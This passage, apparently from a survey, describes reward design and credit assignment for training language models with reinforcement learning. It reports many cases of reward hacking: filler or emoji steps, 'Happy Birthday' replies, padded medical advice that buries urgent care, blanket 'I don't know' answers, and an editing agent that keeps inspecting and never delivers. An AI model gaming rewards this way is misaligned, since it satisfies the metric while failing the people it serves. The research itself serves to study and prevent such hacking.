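The best recent evidence for local credit comes from MRTPO, the method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. It needs no token labels and no extra model. For each reward, it takes the information that the checking program uses, such as an instruction, a correct query or a database error message. MRTPO then runs the policy over its finished response twice, once with the information for all the rewards in context and once with only that reward's information left out.

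At each position, MRTPO compares the policy's next-token probabilities in the two contexts, P and Q:

relevance = √(JS(P, Q) / ln 2), where JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all possible next tokens. The relevance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If only two tokens are possible, and one has a probability of 90% with the information and 10% without it, the relevance is 0.73. The token's weight for that reward is

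weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (relevance / average relevance in the response).

A token with four times the average relevance gets 2.5 times the reward's advantage, while a token with no relevance gets half of it. The weights average 1, so each reward keeps its total influence on the response. In one example, a query refers to a table as "telefone" when its name in the database is "phone". The error message changes the policy's prediction most at "telefone", so that word gets much of the penalty.

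Relevance compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position, so for a given instruction it doesn't depend on which token the policy chose there. Apart from the division by the response's average, the weights for a single reward change how strongly training acts at each position without changing which token it favors there. They avoid the reversals that Shapley values can cause.

The table compares MRTPO with an even spread of the same advantages. The IFBench figures are the share of responses that met every instruction.

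| Task and model size | Even credit | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion parameters | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| IFBench, 4 billion | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| IFBench, 7 billion | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Tool calls, 1.5 billion | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Tool calls, 3 billion | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The gains are modest, and on another instruction-following test the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 55.3% to 53.5%. The clearest advantage was faster learning. After ten training steps on tool calls, the smallest model used the required format 97% of the time with MRTPO and 2% of the time when every token got equal credit.

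The experiments also include the control that was missing for SCAR and ABC. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each response, the larger database model's score fell to 71.0%, slightly below its score with even credit, so the gain came from putting credit on the right tokens rather than from just making the credit uneven.

Some requirements are easier to locate than others. In responses from the 7-billion-parameter model, a required closing phrase made up 4% of the tokens and received 40% of the relevance. Bullet points made up 86% of the tokens and received 89%, which is close to an even split. When an answer lacks required quotation marks, the relevance moves to the opening token, where the first mark should have been. The relevance model in *Rubrics to Tokens* instead gives almost no relevance to any token when a required opening is missing. MRTPO can thus locate some omissions,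 but a missing argument or caveat often has no fixed place in the response. The paper also says its method can't locate response length, so credit for length is still spread evenly across the tokens.

### When token rewards pay for length

Adding a constant to every response score changes no preference, but adding a constant c to every token reward adds c × T to the total for a response with T tokens. A positive constant therefore rewards longer responses, and a negative one penalizes them. Token rewards that sum to the response score avoid this problem, but many training methods sum separate judgments of tokens or steps.

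In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave each step of a mathematical solution a reward between 0 and 1, in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short, useless steps, some only a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave these steps low scores, such as 0.13, but each one still raised the total, which reached 146 in one solution. Accuracy was lower than with the reward for a correct answer alone.

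Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from every step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scored 0.98 gets 0 and one that scored 0.13 gets −0.37. The other rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so the intermediate scores cancel in the sum and the total can't keep growing with the number of steps. Both made training more stable.

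Rewards that are never positive encourage short responses. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use a trained model's log-probabilities as token rewards. If every token has a probability of 50%, the total reward is −6.9 for ten tokens and −69 for a hundred, so the policy does best by stopping early. They subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through training, which allows rewards of either sign. This removes the automatic penalty for length, although the policy could still gain from longer responses if most of the differences were positive.

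Averaging over steps doesn't solve the problem either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that included the fraction of correct steps. A solution with one wrong step out of four gets 75%, but splitting its three correct steps into 19 raises the fraction to 95%. Their policy learned to break simple operations into many steps.

Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps and then subtracted the average over all steps from all solutions. Suppose one correct solution has a single step worth 1 and another has four steps worth 0.25 each. Both total 1, but the average step is worth 0.4. After subtraction, the first solution totals +0.6 and the second −0.6. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. *Stop Summation* also found solutions with one step or none, and changed its baseline from steps to tokens to prevent this.

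Length can affect training even when every response gets a single score. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines a common version of GRPO that divides a response's advantage by its length. With an advantage of +1, each token gets 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.005 in a 200-token answer, which favors short correct answers. With an advantage of −1, the longer answer has the smaller penalty per token, which favors long wrong ones. The paper warns that researchers may mistake the resulting growth in length for better reasoning. (The even split discussed earlier had the opposite effects because its credit was the return-to-go.)

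A wrong reward on the token that ends a response can change the length of every answer. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) studies training in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. The two models used different tokens to end a response, so training penalized the student for using its own, and its responses kept growing. Letting either token stop generation didn't fix the problem, but treating the two tokens as a single action in the training objective brought lengths back to the teacher's level.

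A more direct way to control length is to score the length of the whole response. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write step-by-step instructions, adds a reward that falls when an answer's length is too far from a reference answer's. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 98 tokens and scored 43.5 on the paper's test. In a preliminary run without it, the model averaged 130 tokens and scored 54.4. The paper attributes the higher score to the model exploiting the judge with verbose answers, but some of the extra text may have made the instructions more complete.

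## Combining part scores without adding them

When a reward is a sum, a policy can make up for a bad part by adding good ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can harm medical advice. In the usual method, a judge model checks an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its score on such lists from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. The trained model wrote four times as much as before, and in one emergency its advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

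When part scores are added, a criterion contributes the same amount however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as the correct decision to send a patient to hospital, and it is much easier to write. To measure this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, similarly warns that an agent rewarded for the number of tests passed may prolong its run just to pass more of them.

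### What each rule pays for

Suppose a response has two parts that score 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the combined score under several rules, and how much it rises if one part improves by 0.1.

| Rule | Total | Gain from improving the weaker part | Gain from improving the stronger part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Product | 0.36 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
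| 0.3 × each part + 0.4 × minimum | 0.55 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0 | +0.10 |

If every part is scored as right (1) or wrong (0), the minimum and the product are both 1 when all parts are right and 0 otherwise. Only the complete set of parts then has a non-zero Möbius coefficient, as in a proof that needs every step. The maximum describes parts that can replace one another, and for two parts the pair's coefficient is −1.

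Under an all-or-nothing rule, the value of getting one part right depends on the others. If a policy meets each criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest, its expected reward is the product of these probabilities. Increasing pᵢ therefore raises the expected reward in proportion to the product of the other probabilities. Suppose a policy meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. Improving the hard one to 30% raises the expected reward by 0.081, while improving an easy one to 100% raises it by 0.018. If the reward were the average of the three scores, either improvement would raise it by 0.033.

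*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies this rule within groups. It sorts the criteria for each case into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the full method, called ProRubric, each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

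| Reward | Criteria met | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum over criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum over groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

For the last row, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score, an option that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter while still adding the scores recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The strictness of the rule doesn't seem essential, because a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3.

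None of these rewards brought the score for the main decision back to its starting level. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The harm also depends on the task. Under the ordinary sum, the corresponding score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

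### Sums with terms for pairs

Between a plain sum and an all-or-nothing rule is a sum with extra terms for pairs of parts. Decision theorists use one called the 2-additive Choquet integral. *BACQ* (2024), which designs benchmarks for quantum computers, writes it as

score = Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ uᵢⱼ min(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ vᵢⱼ max(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where the a's are scores for single criteria and the weights w, u and v are non-negative and add up to 1. A minimum term rewards a pair only if both scores are high, and a maximum term rewards it if either is. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that the Shapley values of this formula can be calculated exactly. A criterion's overall importance is its own weight plus half the weight of each pair it belongs to. In the example above with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, each part has an importance of 0.5, the same as in a plain average. The importance values alone therefore don't show that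 the weaker part matters more.

Often one criterion makes sense only if another holds. An answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false, and a missing medical disclaimer matters only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, adjust for such links. If criterion i depends on criterion j alone, and the judge gives them probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, criterion i counts as

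λpᵢ + (1 − λ)pᵢpⱼ.

The first term is credit for i alone, and the second is credit for the pair. The constant λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if i doesn't apply without j. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.3 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite. The use of evidence then counts as 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.40.

Lv and colleagues compared this rule with a plain sum and with a hard gate, which removes all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. The scores below are averages over three tests of medical, writing and legal tasks.

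| Model | Plain sum | Hard gate | Pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the sum, probably because one wrong verdict from the judge can cancel credit an answer deserves. These results don't necessarily conflict with those for ProRubric, where grouping beat the sum. Lv and colleagues' medical test is HealthBench, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a higher score on HealthBench's usual criteria accompanied worse decisions.

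The total from pair terms can also grow too large, because a response with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) first penalized each sentence once for every earlier sentence it resembled, so five near-identical sentences would receive 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 penalties. This punished long responses too heavily, so the final method compares each sentence with only the most similar earlier one.

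### The worst step decides

PURE, the training method in *Stop Summation*, values a mathematical solution by its lowest-scoring step. A process reward model gives each step i a reward rᵢ, and PURE changes it to

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The weights add up to 1, and low-scoring steps get more weight. As the constant T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full reward and all the others get zero. The return-to-go then equals the worst step's reward at every step up to and including that one, and zero afterwards. The rest of the training code stays the same.

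The table applies the rule to a real attempt at rotating a complex number. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the first error is in step 5. The last three columns show the return-to-go. PURE's experiments used T = 0.1.

| Step | Reward | Ordinary sum | PURE, T = 1 | PURE, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
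| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum strongly encourages the planning steps and discourages every attempt to carry out the plan. Policies trained on it learned to write "thinking" steps without ever solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum rule, training was stable for more than 200 steps.

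PURE can still give the wrong credit because the credit for a step also depends on the other steps' scores. Suppose the first step scores 0.9 and the second could score 0.8 or 0.95. With T = 0.1, the second step's credit is 0.58 if it scores 0.8 but only 0.36 if it scores 0.95, so training reinforces the worse step more. Shapley values can cause the same kind of reversal, and here it affects steps with positive scores. Crediting every step with the minimum score would avoid this, but then the credit wouldn't show where the mistake was.

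The best results came from adding a reward for correct final answers on a random tenth of the 8,000 training problems. The table is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and AMC23 is a competition test of 40 problems.

| Training reward | AMC23 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| Checked answers only | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| Minimum rule only | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| Minimum rule and 10% checked answers | 82.5% | 53.3% |

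AMC23 accounts for most of the last row's lead over the minimum rule alone. On the other four benchmarks, the average is 46.0% with the checked answers and 45.4% without them. Two other base models also did best with the combination, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the main result suggests. The gain in speed is clearer, since on one benchmark the policy needed about 30% as many training steps with process rewards as with checked answers alone to reach the same accuracy.

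The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Without checked answers, process rewards kept rising after step 270 while accuracy dropped sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A response without a bad step has a high minimum even if it contains no solution, and the process reward model scores each step using only the text so far, so the score can't reflect that the response ends there. Checked answers prevented this, but in a run with doubled process rewards, the policy learned to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five steps.

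The same kind of weighting can help train the process reward model itself. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the probability that each prefix of a solution contains an error, using only whether the final answer is right. When they took the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution, the network learned to judge only the complete text and gave meaningless values for earlier prefixes. They fixed this with a weighted average that favors high probabilities but gives every prefix some weight. If the weights are too even, training treats sound steps in bad solutions as errors, and if they are too uneven, it ignores all but one of the errors.

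### No reward for a response with a false claim

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward for factual accuracy. A language model compares the whole response with passages from web pages. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

They compared this with VeriScore, which, like FActScore, measures the share of claims that are correct. A policy can raise that share without removing any errors. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, and adding ten obvious true claims raises its score to 0.9. Under the binary rule, the answer scores 0 until both false claims are gone. The table shows what share of each policy's claims were false on two tests, and how often an AI judge preferred its answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

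| Training reward for Qwen3-8B | False claims: biographies | False claims: WildHallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| Share of correct claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

The paper gives two starting rates for long answers, 76.2% in its introduction for biographies alone and 61.9% in its results for the average of both tests. The binary reward lowered the average to 37.5%, and rewarding the share of correct claims lowered it to 40.6%. Nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from the biographies. The two rewards differed more in their effect on helpfulness. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% from its starting value with the binary reward and by 22.8% with the other.

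The binary reward worked mainly by removing false claims. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy trained on the share of correct claims tended to write vague, general text instead.

The two rewards also differ in how they check facts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. VeriScore extracts each claim and asks whether the evidence supports it, while the binary reward only looks for contradictions, so a claim that the evidence doesn't mention costs nothing. Chen and colleagues partly separated these differences by testing three other rewards:

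- VeriScore converted to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5
- the share of claims that nothing contradicts
- a rating from 0 to 10 by the same model that looks for contradictions in the binary method

The first of the three was still sensitive to style and lowered the quality of answers, the second led to less relevant statements, and the third rewarded styles the judge favored. The rating is the closest comparison because it keeps the same judge and drops only the binary rule. The pass mark of 0.5 is a poor test of all-or-nothing scoring, since an answer could pass with almost half its claims wrong.

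A policy can also avoid contradictions by saying very little. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, its answers became short and uninformative. On short factual questions, "I don't know" earns the full reward. After training, the policy gave that answer to 55.2% of the questions in one test, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong.

### Dense rewards anchored by a final score

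Step rewards can also supplement a score for the final result, as in PURE, which uses checked answers. The final score covers interactions among all the parts, while step rewards give earlier and more local signals. The two need to be balanced because step rewards can outweigh the final score.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers. One model judged each turn of its work, and another helped score the finished result. The credit for every token in turn t was

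credit = A(final result) + λ × A(turn t),

where A(final result) compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the same task, and A(turn t) compares the turn with the same turn of those attempts. In one run λ stayed at 0.5. In another it fell to zero between the 20th and 30th of the 50 training updates. "Fine Cut" is the longest task, in which the agent adds sound and transitions.

| Training reward | All tasks | Fine Cut | Attempts cut off by a limit |
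|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Final result only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn reward, constant weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn reward, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With the constant weight, the turn rewards kept rising after update 30 while the scores for final results fell. The agent inspected more footage, reasoned longer and made three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on final results alone, but it often ran out of turns before delivering anything. The turn reward compares a turn only with others at the same point, so if the judge scores another careful inspection above handing in the work, the reward encourages the agent to continue. Fading out the turn reward kept much of the careful inspection and let most attempts finish.

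The score on Fine Cut improved even with the constant weight. Before training, the judge rated 17% of its turns good and 36% bad, so one score for the whole attempt mixed many good and bad decisions. In the task of choosing shots, 55% of turns were rated good and 9% bad, and the constant turn reward lowered the score from 0.657 before training to 0.482.

Fixed rules for combining scores can give the final result more influence. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that computing separate advantages for steps and final results worked better than adding the rewards first. But Zhao and colleagues also computed separate advantages, so doing this isn't always enough. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) applies a reward model's score only when a program confirms that the answer follows the instructions. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models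 to answer questions about images, specified failures cancel the credit for both the answer and the other criteria.

Partial credit can also leave the best policy unchanged. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards an attempt for each intermediate point it reaches in a reference solution. An attempt that solves the problem by another route might miss many of those points and earn less than a failed attempt. The method therefore counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so any attempt that solves the problem gets full credit.

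### Sparse signals, misjudged steps and partial credit

Strict rules often leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If ten claims are each right 90% of the time, independently, the whole response is right only 35% of the time. When every attempt at a prompt gets the same reward, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. This happened for about two thirds of the prompts when ProRubric used a single group. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that even converting each criterion to pass or fail before adding creates many ties. But *Rubrics to Tokens* points out that the share of requirements met is ambiguous, since two responses can have the same share but meet different requirements.

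Strict rules also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims. If the reward is the share of correct claims, a response with 20 true claims loses 2% of its reward on average. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it loses the whole reward 33% of the time. A response with five true claims would lose it only 10% of the time, which gives the policy an incentive to make fewer claims. The minimum rule has the same weakness, because each added step is another chance for an undeserved low score.

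Finally, a strict rule gives no credit for partial improvement, such as correcting one of two false claims. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial credit can stall training. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the pressure to produce a response is its probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy gives a half-right answer 30% of the time, a fully right one 1% of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time.

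| Reward for a half-right answer | Pressure towards half-right | Pressure towards fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.102 | +0.008 |
| 0 | −0.003 | +0.010 |

With partial credit, the half-right answer gains about twelve times as fast as the right one, and the policy can stay stuck on it for a very long time. Without partial credit, only the right answer gains. But the policy must first find it, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time.
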